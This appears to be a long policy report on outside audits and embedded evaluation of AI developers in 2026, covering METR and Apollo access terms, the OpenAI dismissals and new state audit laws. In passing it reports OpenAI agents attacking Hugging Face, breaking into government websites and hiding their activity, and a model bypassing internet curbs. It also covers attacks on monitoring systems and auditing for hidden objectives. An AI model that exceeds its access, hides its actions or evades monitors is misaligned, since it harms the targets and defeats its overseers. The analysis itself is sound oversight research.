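California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If that number is right, the table lists only a small share of them.

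Outsiders sometimes added facts after a company's first disclosure. On 1 October the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had hidden their activity after getting into government websites. OpenAI had also let three researchers investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers. On 26 August the three researchers reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

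The investigators initially had two days on site, and six in total after two further invitations, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have worse judgement than human researchers. An investigation like this can establish that something serious happened, but it can easily miss things.

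### Why audits cannot take all the credit for the training pauses

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. It later cancelled the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its instructions.

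These pauses are documented, but their causes have to be inferred. OpenAI announced its August pause eight days before the investigators published their report. It may have known by then roughly what they would write, but it also knew that its agents had attacked another company, which was reason enough to pause.

News agencies gave different causes for the September pause. Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026) traced it to the training incident of 20 September, while Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026) linked it to the summer's incidents. Neither agency attributed the pause to an auditor.

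The companies were also under other pressure. A senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, federal regulators were investigating the industry, and nearly 1,400 people had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, according to one signatory's post quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. No similar developer free of both incidents and public pressure was available for comparison. Outside review may have made it harder to resume training quietly, but nobody has measured whether it did.

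### What developers changed after a review

There is clearer evidence that reviewers influenced what developers wrote. Since 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For the first review, METR (2025) received unredacted drafts and written answers and could interview staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. One covered the 11 February version, and the other covered a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision.

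Anthropic also revised its February 2026 argument about the danger of models automating AI research, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and question framing of a staff survey on which Anthropic had relied. An unfavourable judgement therefore did reach the public. These reviews show that Anthropic improved its written reasoning, but they don't show that it ran its models more safely.

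Tests of security systems come closer to changing practice. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found vulnerabilities. A developer has good reason to fix such vulnerabilities whether or not the public hears of them.

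METR's right to publish varied between projects. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. METR disclosed this condition, but readers cannot know what METR would have written without it.

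Companies also volunteered unflattering facts. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that, for eleven months, its human feedback platforms had lacked the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

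The available evidence does not show that an auditor prompted this admission. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an external review of the company's report but had not. However, outside groups later reviewed parts of it, and Anthropic may have expected them to.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. In September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked three of the company's safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the secret designs of its models. Some of them had set their chats with that person to disappear.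 OpenAI dismissed all three a week after the request.

OpenAI said on 1 October that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers dispute this, and each gives a different account of the reason:

- **Korbak** had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong.
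- **Balesni** wrote that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports both men's accounts.
- **Wang** said the reason OpenAI gave her was access to an executive's email. She says she had this access for recruiting, opened a confidential message by accident and told the executive, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

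On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board members. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

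OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings and said it was still committed to outside assessors. Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* contains the full statement.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public record. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and only the researchers' word supports their account of what managers told them. Someone leaking secrets would be expected to use disappearing messages, but many people use them out of habit. A company may also have another motive for enforcing its rules even when someone has broken them.

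Balesni later wrote that former colleagues were afraid of having their phones searched, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, and nobody appears to have surveyed the staff.

Even if OpenAI was entirely right, the dismissals could make other employees less candid, because they do not know exactly what the three did wrong. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million in pay and shares if OpenAI dismissed him, and he sees a 2 percent chance that talking to an evaluator would lead to his dismissal. The conversation then has an expected cost of $20,000 and little benefit to him beyond a clear conscience. If the company told him precisely which subjects were off limits, he might put the chance at 0.1 percent and the expected cost at $1,000. He could then tell the evaluator about a safety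 problem without guessing whether it was also a trade secret.

### The terms of embedded evaluation

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for a period with access to its internal systems, records or staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. Reuters reported that both companies sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish during the negotiations that followed, although Anthropic later became more open (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

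Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Of the four assessors, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gave the most detailed account of its terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company computers, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
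| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Interviews | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except about what is off limits | OpenAI approves the staff |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
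| What staff say | No special rule reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof to publish it |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may criticise redactions | Two reports, in which Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The Anthropic terms come from CNA and from quotations in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The Apollo terms come mainly from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

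Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the best terms of any of them. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval but receive less information than METR. Those in the lowest tier need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August report.

OpenAI's choice of interviewees drew the most criticism. An employee who is not on the approved list may approach Apollo, but Apollo must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that employees help outsiders see what they are missing, and said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered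 that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Even so, requiring Apollo to inform the company first will hardly encourage an employee to report something about his manager. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews.

The rule about confirming what staff say is easier to defend, because employees can be wrong. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the logs show it, Apollo can publish the claim. If they don't, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm it, and OpenAI will probably want to know where the claim came from. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the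 refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

The other three firms have narrower or vaguer assignments than Apollo. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within the agreed access, though OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work.

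Who pays the evaluators matters too, as the Gujarat experiment suggested. Anthropic says its evaluators should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can afford this independence because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Smaller groups may find it harder, and a computer scientist quoted by CNBC asks who will pay for such work in the long run.

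Even an evaluator who takes no fee needs the developer's permission to do another evaluation. Both companies chose their own evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR cannot order changes and can only publish what it finds.

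### What readers could not see in METR's November report

On 5 November METR published a report on how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. METR had worked on it since August, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research.

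Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed passages included an analysis of what might slow progress down. METR said the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the company had redacted a lot. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

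His argument is plausible, but readers cannot judge how useful the missing passages would be to a competitor without seeing them. This project also began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it does not test the October terms. The finding is awkward for a company whose chief executive has called for a slower pace, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress. The report therefore provides little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a conclusion that alarmed both regulators and investors.

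### Less published information and looser commitments

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added new companies and revised its questions. Adding companies does not explain why Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, although the revised questions may have contributed. The index also gives little credit for vague answers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero on disclosing how it acquires training data, after the company named broad sources such as public information and material from partners. These scores measure how much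 a company discloses and cannot establish whether its disclosures are true.

Companies have also loosened promises that outsiders could have checked. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level of risk before any of its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without fully defining the fourth-level safeguards. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had since set capability thresholds for the fourth level, but it had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website.

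In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). The policy also introduced regular risk reports, so the company now publishes more about its risks while promising less in response to them.

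Outsiders can more easily tell when a company has broken a precise promise than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to rewrite precise promises before they are caught breaking them. Competition is at least as likely a motive, and Anthropic's new condition about competitors supports that explanation. Some promises from 2023 may simply have been based on wrong predictions about how the technology would develop.

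In September 2026, Altman promised that outside evaluators would have access like that of employees. This promise was also easy to check, and the terms OpenAI announced two months later fell well short of it. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase and says it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. In its announcement, the company linked the programme to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House in late September. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise.

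## Which findings carry over to audits of AI developers

Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to undergo annual audits from 2028, and other laws and agreements encourage audits without requiring them. Nobody has yet measured how any of these schemes changes behaviour, so the best guide is evidence from other fields. That evidence applies only if the conditions behind it also hold for AI developers, which depends a good deal on how each scheme is worded.

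### What the laws and agreements require

Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. California and New York already regulated large AI developers, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

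Each of these companies must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, which include following its own framework. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, though the company can restrict copying and note-taking. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. A first violation of the Act can cost the company up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

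California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors rather than developers. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire one, but if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

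The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that a draft stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but legislators weakened the final version to forbid this only during the audit.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm. They may skip this independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a search that includes a public call lasting 20 working days.

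The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. They agreed to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether their safety controls work as intended, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or specify a testing method. The audit clause also does not cover publication of the findings, and it is not legally binding.

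### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can give the same favourable opinion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can judge how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

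Compulsory audits remove the positive signal a company sends by choosing to be audited. Published audit levels could restore that signal, because a developer could pay for AAL-2 when the law required only AAL-1. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a comparable arrangement in a draft of SB 813, which had a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", but the final law contains neither.

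At the intermediate levels, however, an auditor who looks harder but still cannot detect deliberate deception might lead developers to spend more on hiding dangers and less on preventing them, as in Plambeck and Taylor's model of factory audits.

### Six mechanisms and their conditions

The table lists predictions based on evidence from other fields. Nobody has tested them on AI developers, so the confidence ratings are judgements about how well conditions in those fields match conditions in AI development.

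| Mechanism and evidence | Condition | Prediction for AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal checking.** Chilean officers avoided auctions, which had the longer checklist | Auditors count faults in records, and the auditee decides how much to record | Shorter and vaguer safety frameworks | Medium |
| **Size thresholds.** US companies bunched below $75 million of public float | Crossing the line costs more than the growth is worth | Almost no bunching at $500 million of revenue, perhaps some at 10²⁶ operations | High for revenue, low for computing |
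| **Auditors chosen and paid by the auditee.** False readings in Gujarat fell by about 80 percent after a reform | Honest auditors risk losing clients, and nobody repeats their work | Lenient reports, especially on matters of judgement | Fairly high on direction, low on size |
| **Duties to disclose test results.** Economic models predict less testing, but the US lead paint rule did some good | The company decides whether to test, and outsiders cannot tell what it knows | Fewer or easier tests beyond those it has promised | Low to medium |
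| **Confidentiality.** Pilots report mistakes to NASA, but factories also confess to a regulator that promises no secrecy | People fear publication more than punishment | Franker talk about technical weaknesses, little change on misconduct | Low |
| **Penalties on individuals.** Officials in Brazil and China did less after scrutiny | The person pays for acting but not for waiting | Staff tell auditors less, but releases hardly slow down | Medium on candour, low on releases |

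### Documented tests and missing tests

The Illinois auditor checks a company against a framework that the company itself has written, so vague commitments are easier to meet. A developer that promises 30 tests and completes 28 has broken its framework, while one that promises "appropriate testing" has probably complied. The Act limits this advantage by requiring the framework to cover all ten subjects and by making companies publish a justification for any important change, but it does not prescribe any tests.

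An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of audit rule matters. Suppose a new model needs 30 thorough safety tests, each costing $100,000 to run and document. The developer could instead run only six of them, or run 30 easy tests at $30,000 each that would hardly ever reveal a danger. The auditor finds a fault in one test report out of ten, and each fault costs the developer $200,000 in corrections and bad publicity. The developer's total cost is

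cost of testing + faults found × $200,000 + missing tests × penalty for each

If the penalty for a missing test is also $200,000, the totals are:

| Developer's choice | Audit counts faults only | Audit also penalises missing tests | Audit also treats easy tests as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 thorough tests | $3.60 million | $3.60 million | $3.60 million |
| 6 thorough tests | $0.72 million | $5.52 million | $5.52 million |
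| 30 easy tests | $1.50 million | $1.50 million | $7.50 million |

If the audit counts only faults, the short process is cheapest, because every test the developer leaves out saves $100,000 in work and $20,000 in expected faults. The penalty for each missing test therefore has to exceed $120,000 to make the short process unattractive, or $240,000 if the auditor notices only half of the missing tests.

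Once missing tests count heavily against the developer, it switches to easy tests. It chooses the thorough process only if the auditor can also recognise a test that proves little. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures rather than simply accept the company's, which would bring an audit closer to the last column. The Illinois Act falls between the first two columns, because a missing test counts only if the framework promised it.

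The example leaves out the developer's other reasons to test. A company may want to avoid a lawsuit or an embarrassing failure, and its engineers may care about safety. These reasons could easily outweigh a few million dollars at a company with billions in revenue, so the prediction that developers will write vaguer frameworks deserves only medium confidence.

### Staying under the limits

A company with $500 million in revenue is very unlikely to turn customers away to avoid an audit. A hypothetical audit cost of $5 million a year would be 1 percent of its revenue. Splitting the company would not avoid the audit, because the Illinois Act counts affiliates' revenue.

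The computing limit is easier to stay under, because a developer decides how much computing to use for each model. The Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ operations, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by shifting computing to those stages. A company competing to build the most capable model probably has to exceed that figure, so any bunching just below it is more likely among companies somewhat behind the leaders.

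### Results that a company would have to publish

When a large developer releases a new model, the Illinois Act requires it to publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, including the results. This gives the developer some reason to keep tests with uncertain outcomes out of the framework, much as the heater makers preferred not to test. But that argument assumes the company knows no more about the danger than its customers do. A developer that has watched its model through months of training usually knows more, and customers may become suspicious if it publishes little.

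The rule on incidents creates a similar incentive. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer that keeps poor logs may never learn enough to trigger the deadline.

The definition is also narrow. It covers incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-ins of 2026, so a developer might conclude that it need not report a similar one.

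Developers will probably report more problems if they expect someone else to discover them, as polluting factories did after inspections. But outsiders may not notice when a model misbehaves only on its developer's own computers.

### Who may read the audit report

The Illinois Act gives the auditor unredacted material and the public a redacted report. It also exempts incident reports from the state's freedom-of-information law. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and he too is entitled only to the redacted audit report. Unless he obtains the full version by other means, he may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important evidence.

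Companies must state what kind of information they have redacted and why, and keep the full report until five years after they withdraw the model. A later investigation could therefore reveal that a company had hidden an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, which gives companies some reason to redact honestly.

The success of NASA's reporting scheme for pilots is a poor guide to how well anonymous reporting would work for AI developers, partly because the scheme also spares many pilots a penalty. There are also so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company an anonymous report described.

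### Engineers who talk to auditors

The Illinois fines fall on companies, so an engineer doesn't risk a personal fine, but he may still fear retaliation from his employer. The Act forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. This protection covers reports to state or federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

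The outside auditor is not on this list. An engineer who tells the auditor that someone switched off a monitoring system may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, although other whistleblower laws may help. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers gives employees reason to care about this difference. Legislators could remove it by adding auditors to the list.

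The evidence that scrutiny makes people avoid decisions probably carries over less well. Chinese land officials on fixed salaries gained little from another land auction, while many employees of AI companies own shares and gain if a model sells. A senior manager the auditor names as responsible for safety may become more cautious, but colleagues who want the model released will press for approval.

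### The dispute over a market in auditors

Supporters of independent verification want private organisations to do work that governments lack the staff and technical knowledge to do. Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, proposes that the government set safety standards and license private verifiers. Developers who volunteer for certification would receive partial protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023. Verifiers would compete to find better ways of measuring safety. Freedman argues that separating technical facts from political choices would protect the facts.

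Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that verifiers would compete on speed and price. He compares them with the agencies that rated bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings and could go to a more compliant agency if one hesitated to give the top grade. The agencies also had government approval, but any penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier because much of the harm would fall on other people, whereas someone buying a building wants strict fire rules to keep it from burning down.

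Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors but propose safeguards against this danger. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both California bills and called them "a thoughtful and durable framework", but this endorsement does not answer Scholl.

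His objection applies less to the final California law than to the early draft, because a favourable audit no longer creates a presumption that the developer was careful. It applies more to the Illinois Act, which requires companies to hire an auditor but lets them choose which one. Banning fees that depend on the result does not solve the problem, because the auditor will still want to be hired again the next year.

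Gujarat's experience supports Scholl's diagnosis, but it also shows that private auditors can report truthfully under different incentives. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods, but auditors would still compete on accuracy if a regulator gave more assignments, or higher pay, to those whose earlier findings had proved accurate.

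Audits of AI developers require a way to check the auditors. Technicians can check a pollution reading by repeating it, but nobody can check a judgement about the risk of a catastrophe that way. A regulator could instead plant faults for auditors to find. Anthropic researchers tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a hidden objective into a model and asking four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, and an auditor who finds planted faults may still miss a danger nobody has thought of.

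### The case for working inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) argues for deeper access because companies will use their most advanced systems internally, including for AI research, before anyone outside sees them. Testing only the finished product could therefore come too late. The incidents of 2026 fit this argument, since several happened during training or testing rather than through a product on sale.

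On-site inspections of large euro area banks seem to have had a more lasting effect than remote reviews, which offers some support for having evaluators work on-site at AI developers. But evaluators who spend months among a developer's staff may become less critical, as auditors who returned to the same supplier seem to have done. Regularly replacing some of the evaluators could reduce this risk, but the team would lose people who have learned how the developer's systems work.

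Being inside the building also helps only if the evaluators can speak freely to staff, which OpenAI's terms for Apollo restrict.

### What weakens the comparison

A large AI developer covered by the Illinois Act will know that an audit is coming every year, whereas Brazilian mayors had to guess their chance of one. Research on how the chance of an audit deters misconduct is therefore less useful here than research on what auditors notice during an audit. There are also few such developers, so each one is an important client for its auditor, and researchers will have hardly any similar companies to compare after the law takes effect.

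AI companies change faster than most audited organisations. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Last year's audit of an AI developer may describe models the company no longer uses, so it would help the next auditor less than an old tax audit helps in checking a taxpayer who lives on a steady pension.

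The standards for auditing AI developers are also unsettled. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these come mostly from accounting and do not specify how to test whether a model would deceive its developer. An audit that rewards today's testing methods could slow the search for better ones, as holding forecasters accountable for their process may have done in the forecasting tournament. Judging developers on results would avoid this, but could mean discovering that a safety process had failed only after a catastrophe.

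Qualified auditors are scarce, which is why the EU code has an exception for companies that cannot find one. If the Illinois duty increases demand faster than auditors can train, some audits will go to beginners. In audits of supplier factories, less experienced auditors found fewer violations, so a rapid expansion of auditing might produce more favourable reports without any improvement in safety.

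The possible harm also differs in size. Much of the evidence on deterrence concerns padded invoices and rigged purchases, where officials can learn from a penalty and the public can recover some of the money. The Illinois Act's maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company it covers. If a model caused damage greater than its developer's value, victims would bear the rest, much as the deposit insurer did when risky savings and loans failed. None of the schemes described here lets the auditor stop the owners from taking that risk.

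This also means that defensive reluctance to act, a drawback of audit in public administration, could be one of its benefits in AI. Patients lose when a hospital head is afraid to buy a useful scanner. But if a developer delays a model because it cannot yet explain its test results to an auditor, the delay may protect people, though it also postpones whatever good the model would have done and may help a less careful competitor.
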